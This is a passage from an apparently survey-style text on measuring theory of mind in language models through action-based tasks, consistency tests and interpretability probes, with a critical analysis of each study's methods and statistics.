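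2. Test each agent's recall of what it observed. After it has acted, copy its memory and ask the copy plain questions, such as whether the handle is broken and who was in the room. Asking the agent beforehand could remind it of the fact. Report accuracy separately for runs with correct recall.
3. Run every scenario with all private information shared, using the same models as in the real test. Failures in this version come from planning, navigation or the format.
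4. Make sure that an agent acting only on its own knowledge would get some items wrong. Then change the agent's own goals while keeping the evidence about its partner identical, and see whether its answers about the partner move.
5. Give the model the same scene as a written story with a question and the same options.
6. Give people the same role, with the same information and no more. Drop or separately report the items on which they disagree.
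7. Keep the personality descriptions identical across matched versions, then repeat the whole set with different ones.
8. Score outcomes from the recorded state of the world where possible. Where a text needs a rating, have several people rate it without seeing the model's own score, and publish their agreement.
9. Show transcripts to a fresh copy of the model, mixed with real conversations, and ask which are tests. This measures how recognisable the simulation is, although it can't show what the model had recognised while it was acting.

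## Measuring what the model does with an inferred belief

A tester can ask a model where Sally thinks her marble is, or where she will look for it. An action-based measure instead scores what the model does. For example, the tester can run a simulation in which the model plays Sally's friend and Sally's bus leaves in two minutes, then score whether the model tells her the marble is in the box. The prompt doesn't ask what Sally believes, so to help her, the model has to notice that her belief matters, work out what it is, and choose an action that fits.

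Experiments since 2023 have found models that correctly answer questions about what a person believes but then fail to help that person. More recent experiments have found a few models that help appropriately but answer incorrectly. Some of these results have explanations that have little to do with reasoning about other minds.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what another agent thinks or will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's behaviour to that agent). They argue that psychologists can usually test prediction alone because people normally act on what they predict, but that nobody should assume language models do the same.

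Their simplest experiment had open models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best reply to constant Rock is constant Paper, which a sensible player finds within a few rounds. The researchers also prompted each model to predict the partner's moves. They measured its play by regret, the points it lost per round compared with the best reply:

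$$\frac{\Delta}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^{*}-r_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is what the player earned in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best reply would have earned. A player that moves at random earns 0 on average, which is 1 point per round less than the best reply would earn.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points it would have lost by acting on its predictions |
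|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The last column follows from the predictions. Llama-2 70B predicted wrongly in 3.2% of rounds. Replying to a wrong prediction loses 1 point if it leads to a tie and 2 if it leads to a loss, or 1.5 on average, so wrong predictions should account for a loss of about 0.05 points per round (3.2% of 1.5). The model actually lost 0.97 points per round, about as many as a random player would, even though it predicted its partner almost perfectly.

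The size of this gap depends on how the tester collects the predictions. Mixtral predicted 96.7% of moves correctly when the researchers read off its next-word probabilities, 59.6% when they asked it a question, and 33.5% when it reasoned step by step first, which is no better than guessing. In that last format, it played better than it could have by acting on its predictions.

### Where the points were lost

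One explanation is that the models fail to connect their predictions to their choices. Riemer and colleagues put the model's prediction into the prompt to help it make this connection. They also ran an "oracle" condition, in which the prompt stated the partner's actual next move. Llama-3 70B lost 0.26 points per round when given its own prediction and 0.24 when given the true move. The learning program lost 0.08 without either.

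A player that has been told its partner will play Rock only has to work out what beats Rock, with nothing left to infer about the partner. Most of Llama-3's lost points therefore came from choosing a move, which is an auxiliary demand. The researchers suspect that the models struggle to reason over a long record of rounds. Results from the Prisoner's Dilemma fit this, since Llama-3 did much better when the prompt left out either the payoffs or the history.

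The learning program had the best score in the table, but it only tracks which moves have followed which and what they earned. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves, not how it does so. A tester who wants to claim that a model reasons about minds needs a partner whose moves depend on what the partner has seen or been told, because a model can predict a partner that always plays Rock without considering what that partner believes.

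They do offer a useful check on whether a task requires any adaptation, which is the average regret from playing the best reply to one partner against another partner drawn at random. For example, the best reply to Rock is Paper, and its regret is 0 points against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors, an average of 1 point per round. If the average is near zero, one fixed reply works with every partner, and a high score is no evidence that the model adapted to anyone.

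A model can also play better than its predictions would suggest. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.07 points per round against the fixed partners, slightly less than the learning program did. Yet it predicted 63.7% of their moves correctly, and would have lost 0.54 points per round by acting on those predictions. It lost 0.91 against partners that responded to its moves. A tester who asked only for predictions would have ranked this model below Llama-2.

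### Using a belief that nobody asks about

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between literal and functional theory of mind a "knowing-doing gap". A related gap appears even when the model only reads a story and answers a question, if the answer depends on a belief that the question doesn't mention.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould and whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. It is also told that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the model must work out that nobody can see into the can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers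 kept only those in which three annotators approved every part.

The updated results cover 21 models. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
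| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 scored well below the older o1-preview on both of the harder questions, so newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is far below what guessing would give. The model usually called the purchase unreasonable, which would have been correct if Mary had known about the mould.

One of GPT-4o's written explanations shows how this can happen. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, putting safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake. The explanation wrongly treats information given to the model as information the neighbour also has.

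The true-belief controls described earlier would have exposed a weakness in these results. The main character is unaware in every SimpleToM story, so the right answer to the awareness question is always no, and the right answer to the judgment question is always that the action was reasonable. A model that tends to say "not aware" and to disapprove of anything involving mould or snakes would produce the published gap without tracking Mary's knowledge in either question. The missing control is easy to write. If a shop assistant has just told Mary about the mould, the right answers to all three questions are reversed.

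In another valuable control, Gu and colleagues reminded the model of its own answer to the awareness question before asking what Mary would do.

| Model | Behaviour, no help | Behaviour, reminded | Judgment, no help | Judgment, reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 25.8% |

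All three models could mostly predict behaviour once they were reminded of the belief, but they had failed to recall it unprompted. General advice to consider everyone's mental state made little difference, and an instruction to think step by step left all three below 40% on the judgment question. The reminder did not fix the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama, so something else is wrong there, perhaps a broader tendency to avoid calling a purchase of mouldy food reasonable.

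*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) had found a similar drop with a test called Thinking for Doing, in which the model has to choose an action that takes account of what the characters believe. GPT-4 got 93% on ordinary questions from ToMi and 50% on the action version, while people got 100% and 90%. Guessing scores 50% on the questions but only 26% on the actions, so the raw drop exaggerates the difference. Rescaling each score, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, gives

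$$\frac{0.93-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.86, \qquad \frac{0.50-0.26}{1-0.26}\approx 0.32$$

For people, the same calculation gives 1.00 and 0.86, so GPT-4's score still fell far more than theirs. GPT-3.5 and the smaller PaLM 2 model scored about 15% on the action version, well below chance, which suggests they were following a wrong rule.

### Finding out what someone wants

A model that has to persuade somebody may need to discover their beliefs before it can use them. To study this, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game called MindGames in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose one particular proposal. The target doesn't know four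 of the effects and has its own preferences.

The target is a program that believes what it is told, answers truthfully when asked what it knows or likes, and never volunteers information. If it learns two of the facts it is missing, it switches to the persuader's proposal. If it learns all of them, it prefers a different proposal, so a persuader that tells it everything loses. The persuader can see the target's knowledge and preferences in the "revealed" condition but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

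Random talk rarely wins. Suppose a persuader picks six facts at random, with repeats allowed. To win, the picks must include both helpful facts and neither of the other two missing ones:

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^6 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{9}\right)^6 + \left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right)^6 \approx 0.075$$

The first term is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the rest removes the cases where a helpful fact is missing. The result matches the researchers' 7.5% baseline, which they rounded up to 10% for their main tests.

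| Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 124 people | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview (2024) | roughly 10–20% | 78% |
| o3 (2025) | 6% | 65% |

The paper reports o1-preview's score in the hidden condition inconsistently, but it was not significantly above 10%. The o3 results come from a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In the hidden condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about the target's knowledge or wishes and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and disclosed 5.3.

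Moore and colleagues take the earlier results as evidence that people have a causal model of other minds which language models lack. Their own variations suggest a narrower conclusion, that o1-preview could use the target's answers when asking for them was explicitly listed as a move. When it had to choose on each turn between disclosing a fact and asking about the target's mind, it won 80% of games, about the same as in the revealed condition. In another variation, adding an example of a successful game to the prompt raised its score to 60%. Each variation covered only 20 games, but the jump to 80% is too large to be luck.

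The human scores are also hard to interpret. If people struggled mainly to infer what was in the target's mind, revealing it should have helped, but they did slightly worse. Some people won every round, while others won none. The game involves up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many people had trouble understanding the instructions.

The follow-up replaced the program with human targets. When these people played assigned roles, o3 persuaded them in 51% of hidden games, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though the difference was not significant. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game, and it would have persuaded the original program in just 2% of the same conversations. When the targets argued from their real opinions, o3 persuaded them in 43% of hidden games and 94% of revealed ones.

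These later comparisons are small, with 18 to 62 games in each group, after the researchers excluded many targets whose opening choice didn't fit their preferences. Even so, the difference between human and programmed targets is striking. People volunteer what they want, go along with a proposal when they lose nothing by it, and may respond to a large number of arguments, so a persuader can win them over without working out what they know. More realistic tests may therefore give better evidence about how a product will affect people but worse evidence about theory of mind.

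### Arranging what others believe

Slater and colleagues removed the conversation. Their test, NCP-ExploreToM, gives the player a list of facts and beliefs to bring about by moving people and objects between rooms. The characters do as they are told and believe what they last saw. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, while it is actually in reception. One solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

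The 24 basic goals cover six patterns of belief, from a simple true belief to a false belief about someone's false belief, and four subjects: where a person is, where an object is, which container it is in, and what state it is in. Adding 64 pairs and 32 triples of these goals brings the total to 120. The researchers set each one in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, which gives 600 tasks. In 440 of these, at least one belief must be false.

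In the question version of each task, the model reads a story in which the goal has already been reached, then answers questions about each part of the goal, such as where Olivia believes the laptop is. It passes only if every answer is right. Six models took both versions in 2026, and 40 people did 15 action tasks each. The true-belief figures in this table are calculated from published variances and differences between groups.

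| | True beliefs, acting | False beliefs, acting | False beliefs, answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

Slater and colleagues argue that even the true-belief tasks require theory of mind, because the player must make sure that people see the right events. The two Haiku models' results make this doubtful, since they passed almost as many true-belief tasks as human participants did and practically none of the others. In the instructions for human participants, everyone and everything starts in one room. If the models started the same way, they could have succeeded by keeping the group together, without considering what anyone saw.

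GPT-5 outperformed people on false beliefs, but the two took slightly different tests. People did badly in a pilot with text, so the researchers gave the paid volunteers an interface that the models did not have, with a picture of the rooms and characters they could drag around. The volunteers also had to pass two practice tasks first, so the comparison includes only people who had mastered the basics.

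The researchers also report that GPT-5's pass rate varied more across the five settings than people's did, with a variance of 0.0022 compared with 0.0001. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each setting has only 120 tasks, and at GPT-5's overall pass rate, chance alone could produce a variance of about 0.0012.

### Whether answers predict actions

GPT-5 passed 350 of the 440 false-belief tasks by acting and 338 by answering, while Sonnet 4.5 passed 209 by acting and 355 by answering. GPT-5's totals are similar, but they don't show whether it failed the same tasks in both formats. The researchers could check this because every action task has a matching question version.

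| | Passed both | Passed only by answering | Passed only by acting | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |

GPT-5's two results disagree on 136 tasks, nearly a third of the total. To measure how well a failed answer predicts a failed action, Slater and colleagues use the normalised failure lift:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{action fails}\mid\text{answer fails})-P(\text{action fails})}{1-P(\text{action fails})}$$

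The numerator is the increase in the probability that the action fails once the tester learns that the answer failed. The denominator is the largest possible increase. $L$ would be 1 if every failed answer came with a failed action, and 0 if failed answers gave no information about actions.

GPT-5 failed 102 question versions and also failed the action in 28 of those, or 27.5%. Overall, it failed 90 of 440 actions, or 20.5%:

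$$L_{\text{GPT-5}} = \frac{0.275-0.205}{1-0.205}\approx 0.088$$

Sonnet 4.5 failed 85 question versions and also failed the action in 59 of those, or 69.4%. Overall, it failed 231 actions, or 52.5%:

$$L_{\text{Sonnet 4.5}} = \frac{0.694-0.525}{1-0.525}\approx 0.356$$

A tester would therefore learn little from GPT-5's wrong answers about which situations it handles badly. Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers are a moderately useful guide, but most of its failed actions were on tasks where it had answered every question correctly.

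A low lift is consistent with separate abilities for answering and acting, but it doesn't prove them. Each model attempted each version once. If GPT-5 has one ability and makes occasional random slips, its failures will fall on different tasks in the two versions and the lift will be close to 0. Repeating every task several times would show which failures recur. The measure is also unreliable for extreme scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed every action, so the numerator and denominator are both 0 and the paper's value of 0.000 is meaningless.

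It isn't clear why GPT-5 did no worse by acting. Slater and colleagues suggest that an action format may suit models because developers increasingly train them to work as agents. The action version may also be easier because there are often several ways to bring about a belief, while a question has one right answer. People took only the action version, so we don't know whether their answers to questions would predict their actions any better.

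A player can also produce most simple false beliefs with a shortcut: show the person the object, send them out, and move the object. The player must track who last saw what, which is part of theory of mind, but need not treat that record as a belief. The nested goals are harder to reach this way, and the newer models did about as well on them as on simple beliefs. That result is better evidence of a general ability than the overall pass rate.

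### Choosing the same word

The word game of Rocca and colleagues (July 2026) makes the right action depend on what the other player knows. In one of its scenarios, a tailor and a surgeon each choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", and win if they choose the same word. The expected choice changes with their knowledge:

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Reason |
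|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither | bicycle | It favours neither profession |

A model can solve the version in which both know by word association alone. Each prompt names a tailor and a surgeon, and "stitches" is the word most closely related to the pair, so a program that compared word meanings would choose it without representing what anyone knows.

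The same program would fail the other two versions. When only the tailor knows the other's profession, the tailor's prompt still names both professions, so the program picks "stitches". The surgeon's prompt names only one, so it picks "scalpel". When neither knows, the program picks "fabric" for one and "scalpel" for the other. A high score in the first version therefore means little unless the model also changes its choice in the others. Most of the 14 models did not change theirs. When only one player knew, they typically made the expected match in 20% to 30% of games, and the player who knew more usually caused the failures.

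Comparing results across the prompts also measures whether a model uses an inferred belief without being prompted to. The three prompts differed in their instructions: give only a word, reason step by step, or think about what the other player knew. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models matched in 10% to 30% of games with the last prompt and almost never with the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro also needed the last prompt to do well in these games.

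The 1,260 games consist of ten scenarios, each played by 14 models in three knowledge conditions with three prompts. Each model's score for one condition and prompt rests on ten games, so a single game moves it by 10 points. The scenarios also overlap. Two pair a tailor with a surgeon and use nearly the same words, and a third has another surgeon.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because it wrote the scenarios. Its judgment of which word belongs to both professions was bound to agree with the answer key. No people have played the game, so it is also unclear whether two strangers would naturally choose "bicycle", or whether many would pick "stitches" because it goes with two other words on the list.

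The same model judged the players' written reasoning. It found many games in which both players had correctly worked out what the other knew but still chose different words, which would be a clear case of literal without functional theory of mind. Rocca and colleagues gave the judge ten examples they had marked themselves but did not measure how often it agreed with people on the rest. The word choices are solid data, but the claims about why models made them need checking by hand.

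Finally, a player's score depends on its partner, and every model played with a copy of itself. If each copy independently makes the expected choice with probability $p$, they match on it with probability $p^2$, so a pair that succeeds in 25% of games could consist of players who are each right half the time. Copies may also match because they share odd associations. Scoring each player's choice separately would solve the first problem, and pairing models with people or different models would help with the second.

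### Separating the belief from the action

Action-based tests also require planning, and a model may fail them for that reason alone. Some of the household tasks used by Juneja and colleagues give agents private goals in addition to the shared one. Gemini-Pro solved 53% of the standard tasks without private goals and 22% of those with them. That drop may have more to do with pursuing both kinds of goal at once than with understanding a partner.

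A model can also succeed through a habit that happens to work. If the model playing Sally's friend tells her where the marble is, it may have inferred that she doesn't know. But a chatbot trained to be helpful might tell her even if she had watched Anne move it. A true-belief version won't catch this if there is no penalty for an unnecessary message. The tester has to make the right action depend on the belief. For instance, either Sally has missed the move or Ben has missed a change in the bus times, and the friend can write to only one of them. The right recipient then depends on who saw what, so a model that always writes to Sally will be wrong half the time.

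The same scene can then be given in several forms:

| Version | What the model has to do | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Say what Sally and Ben each believe | Tracking beliefs, or the question format |
| Action, beliefs stated | Choose whom to write to, after reading what each believes | Choosing or carrying out the action |
| Action | Choose whom to write to | Any of these, or failing to think of the beliefs |

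A model may answer the belief question correctly and pass the action task when the prompt states the belief, but fail the action task when it doesn't. Such a model can infer the belief and can act on a stated one, but doesn't do both together unprompted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions in SimpleToM follow this pattern. If a model fails even when the prompt states the beliefs, as Llama-3 70B often did when told its partner's next move, the tester should check for problems with payoffs, long prompts or planning before concluding anything about theory of mind. If a model passes the action task but fails the belief question, either the question is badly worded or the model can choose the right action without inferring the belief.

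Stating the belief in the prompt supplies information but also hints that the belief is important. Stating something equally prominent but irrelevant instead, such as what Anne believes about the weather, would show how much any extra sentence helps. The tester should also compare a prompt that says Sally is mistaken with one that says she is right. A model that writes to Sally in both cases is not using the stated belief.

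The tester also has to ask the question at the right moment. Juneja and colleagues asked their agents at the end of each task what a partner knew. By then, an agent may have received messages that it didn't have when it acted, so a right answer doesn't show that it had the information in time. The tester should instead ask a copy of the agent saved just before the decision.

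## Testing whether one ability lies behind the scores

GPT-5 passed about as many false-belief tasks by acting as by answering questions, but it often passed different tasks in each format. A model could score this well with separate habits, such as one for moved objects, one for hints and one for deciding whom to tell. People who say a model has theory of mind usually mean that one ability produces all these answers, and they expect that ability to work in untested situations.

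### What correlations between tests can show

If one ability lies behind the scores, those who do well on one test should tend to do well on others. Among people, the link is weak. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* gives an average correlation of 0.089 between the Strange Stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes tests across 27 samples, which means one score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports mostly very weak links among five measures in 207 young adults. The strongest was between the Strange Stories and questions about nested beliefs, both of which require representing another person's view.

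Weak correlations between people's scores on social tests don't prove that people lack a common ability. If nearly all adults understand what a belief is, their scores will differ for other reasons, such as vocabulary. Among language models, however, scores on two social tests could correlate even if the tests measured no common social ability, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Comparing one model's answers with each other gives better evidence.

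### A theory that works in both directions

Psychologists who take the "theory" in "theory of mind" literally think that people predict actions from beliefs and desires, and apply the same principles in reverse to infer mental states from actions. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that even young children expect others to maximise utility, roughly the rewards of an action minus its costs. Researchers call inference from actions to mental states "inverse planning". Computer models of it can closely match people's inferences, according to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*.

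Suppose John believes that a nearby box holds apples and a distant basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket. For an action $a$, beliefs $b$, desires $d$ and real situation $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(d\mid a,b,s)=\frac{P(a\mid b,d,s)\,P(d)}{\sum_{d'}P(a\mid b,d',s)\,P(d')}$$

The prior $P(d)$ is how likely each desire was before John moved. In an invented example, a language model gives a 0.90 probability that John would walk to the basket if he likes only oranges, 0.05 if he likes only apples, and 0.05 if he likes both. If the three desires have equal priors, the model should infer from the walk a 0.90 probability that he likes only oranges. If it instead answers that he probably likes both, either its predictions and inferences don't come from one theory, or it started from different priors.

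### ContainerWorld and MovieWorld

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, turned this into three tests. A model's theory is coherent if its predictions follow systematically from beliefs, desires and costs. It is abstract if it gives the same results in logically equivalent situations, and consistent if its predictions agree with its inferences. The theory needn't resemble a human one. A model that always expected people to seek out what they dislike could pass the tests of abstractness and consistency.

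In ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompts cover nine combinations of what the containers really hold, nine of what the character believes they hold, and three of what the character likes, since no character dislikes both fruits. That makes $9 \times 9 \times 3 = 243$ prompts. In November 2024, the researchers gave all of them to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and recorded the probabilities of "box" and "basket".

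They compared these predictions with HumanToM, a rule-based model of rational action, and with reduced versions that left out beliefs, desires or costs. GPT-4o agreed most with the full model. It agreed less with the rule that considers only cost and therefore always predicts the box, so it must sometimes have predicted a walk to the basket when one was justified.

MovieWorld replaces the fruit with films at a foreign festival. One screening starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each film is action, romance or both. Every ContainerWorld prompt has a counterpart in MovieWorld, so a model with an abstract theory should give matching answers. GPT-4o again agreed most with HumanToM, but less closely than in ContainerWorld. The table below shows how GPT-4o's answers in the two worlds correlated.

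| GPT-4o's task | Correlation between worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Infer beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Infer desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Infer beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations near 1 and conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of other minds.

### How much the two worlds can show

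HumanToM predicts the box in 85% of cases. Walking to the basket is worthwhile only if the character dislikes one fruit and believes that the box holds only that fruit and the basket holds at least some of the other. That is true of four of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, or 36 of the 243 prompts. On the other 207, always answering "box" would match HumanToM. A rule that ignored the character's beliefs and chose by the real contents would agree with HumanToM on 77% of all prompts. The agreement in ContainerWorld is therefore modest evidence of coherence, and a score on the 36 prompts alone would be more informative.

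The lopsided design also affects the correlation of 0.48. Suppose GPT-4o had given plain one-word answers and chosen the distant option 36 times in each world. A correlation of 0.48 would then mean that its answers in the two worlds matched on 87% of prompts overall, but on only 20 of the 36 distant choices, which are the informative cases.

It is less clear that the problem lies in GPT-4o, because the worlds aren't fully equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't skip the romance in an action-romance film and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. The inconvenience differs too, since 50 steps take under a minute and the later film means waiting another 85 minutes. The wording may also have contributed. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*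 (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), includes prompts in which the fruit question is which container John "would" take fruit from, while the film question is which screening Alex "should" go to.

The high correlation for beliefs could also be misleading, because the belief prompts state what the containers or screenings really are. A model that always gave the true state as the character's belief would give matching answers in both worlds, so the correlation would be high even though the model had not separated the character's view from the facts. The low correlation for desires is harder to attribute to a confound, though half-liked films may account for some of it.

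### Whether predictions and inferences agree

For the consistency test, Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own action predictions and compared the result with the mental states it inferred when asked directly. They also used a more lenient check of whether GPT-4o, given a mental state it had inferred, would predict the observed action. They report that GPT-4o failed both tests in both worlds.

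The earlier version gives figures for MovieWorld. In ContainerWorld, it found no positive correlation, though the inferred states reproduced the action more than half the time. The last column of this table, calculated from the design, shows how often HumanToM itself could find a mental state that explains the action.

| Inferred in MovieWorld | Correlation with Bayes' rule | Action reproduced | Possible for HumanToM |
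|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 0.57 | 83.5% | 72% |
| Beliefs | 0.03 | 81.1% | 83% |
| Both | 0.13 | 88.9% | 100% |

HumanToM can't reach 100% on the top two rows because the researchers paired every situation with both actions. Some prompts describe a character who likes both kinds of film but skips the early one, which no belief can explain. GPT-4o could exceed 72% on desires because the check uses its own predictions, which differ from HumanToM's. Choosing mental states at random would reproduce HumanToM's action about half the time, so GPT-4o's scores of 81% to 89% suggest that it is fairly consistent. The earlier version calls this agreement "striking", while the 2026 paper counts anything short of the ceiling as failure.

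The near-zero correlations for beliefs are stronger evidence against a single theory, but the method exaggerates small differences in probability. Suppose GPT-4o assigns a probability of 0.001 to a character choosing the distant option under one belief and 0.00001 under another. Both probabilities practically rule out that choice, yet if the character makes it, Bayes' rule favors the first belief over the second by a factor of 100.

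The earlier version's formulas also give all mental states equal priors, but most people like both apples and oranges. In the John example, if liking both is eight times as likely beforehand as each of the other desires, the probability that he likes only oranges falls from 0.90 to 0.67. A model that used this prior would look inconsistent even though it reasoned correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that their scoring overestimates the probability of "dislikes", because GPT-4o processes the word as two tokens.

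So the study gives good reason to doubt that one stable theory produced GPT-4o's immediate answers, especially about desires, but its title claims more than that.

### People and newer models

Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers to these prompts. HumanToM is a set of rules, and people's predictions may not follow them. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues point out that people often act from habit, and that an account of theory of mind based only on rational planning would be incomplete.

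Human answers matter even if the researchers are only testing GPT-4o against itself, because they still have to say how much agreement is enough. If one group of people answered the fruit questions and another answered the film questions, the correlation between the groups' answers would show how equivalent the worlds are in practice. If people's inferences about desires correlated at 0.9, GPT-4o's 0.18 would be strong evidence against a single ability behind its scores. If they correlated at 0.4, most of the gap between 0.18 and a perfect correlation would come from the materials.

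Apparently nobody has published the full set of tests for a newer model. The method needs word probabilities, which some companies don't provide. In a related experiment from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model estimated how likely each of a diner's actions would be under each possible food preference, and a program then applied Bayes' rule. This gave two correct hypotheses about the diner a probability of 0.371, while asking the model directly gave them 0.047. The model's predictions evidently contained information that it didn't use when asked directly, which fits the findings on GPT-4o.

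*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar check on a system built to infer beliefs and desires. The researchers edited a belief or desire the system had inferred, then compared the goal it predicted with the goal of a simulated agent given the same edit. The agent's goal was among the system's top five predictions in 33% to 47% of cases, well above chance.

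*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. In the main questions, each layer of belief depends on a different event. Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM meet this condition. The researchers asked 900 questions, including easier controls, in both open-ended and seven-option multiple-choice formats. They ran the models in September 2026 without extended reasoning.

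| Model | Open question | Seven options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% |

The story and question are the same in both columns, so an ability to work out nested beliefs should help equally in both. But Claude Opus 5.5's scores differ by 58 points, so either score alone would be misleading. The model may have eliminated wrong options or picked up cues from them.

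These results don't show what the models can do with reasoning switched on. On fourth-order questions, the four models averaged 20.0% when they had to answer immediately and about 60% with reasoning. Twenty people who couldn't reread the stories got 6.7% of such questions right, so a low score on them is also weak evidence that theory of mind is missing.

### What written reasoning reveals

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, can show where the model made a mistake. If the model writes that Sally watched Anne move the marble, when in the story Sally was out, the tester has found a specific error. Similarly, when GPT-4o explained the snake in the toolbox, it treated the neighbour as knowing what only the reader knew.

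A correct trace is weaker evidence, because the model may have reached its answer some other way. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a related problem in a guessing game where a model has to keep a secret concept in mind. When researchers ask for the secret afterwards, the reply shows which concept the model favours at that point, but the model may never have chosen one before they asked. An explanation written after an answer has the same weakness. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but the model may not use every step.

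Testers can check whether a model relied on a step in its written reasoning by editing that step. For example, they change "Sally was outside" to "Sally was watching", let the model continue from there, and see whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on that sentence. A different answer shows that the sentence can affect the result, but the model might still have used the story directly in the original run. Comparing many edits, including irrelevant ones of the same length, gives a better idea of which steps matter.

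### Finding and changing belief information inside a model

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word at each layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict what a character believes from these activations. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain this information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

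Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one example, the right answer is coffee, and the researchers copied in activations from a similar story with the order reversed, where the right answer is tea. Copying them at a late layer of Llama-3-70B changed the answer to "tea", but copying them at a middle layer changed it to "beer", the other drink in the original story. So the middle layers seem to hold a pointer, something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model later uses to retrieve the word itself. The model had answered all 80 cases in each experiment correctly, so the results help explain only its correct answers.

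Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated how language models keep a belief separate from the facts. The models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers searched for a small component of the activations that controlled the answer when swapped between two such texts.

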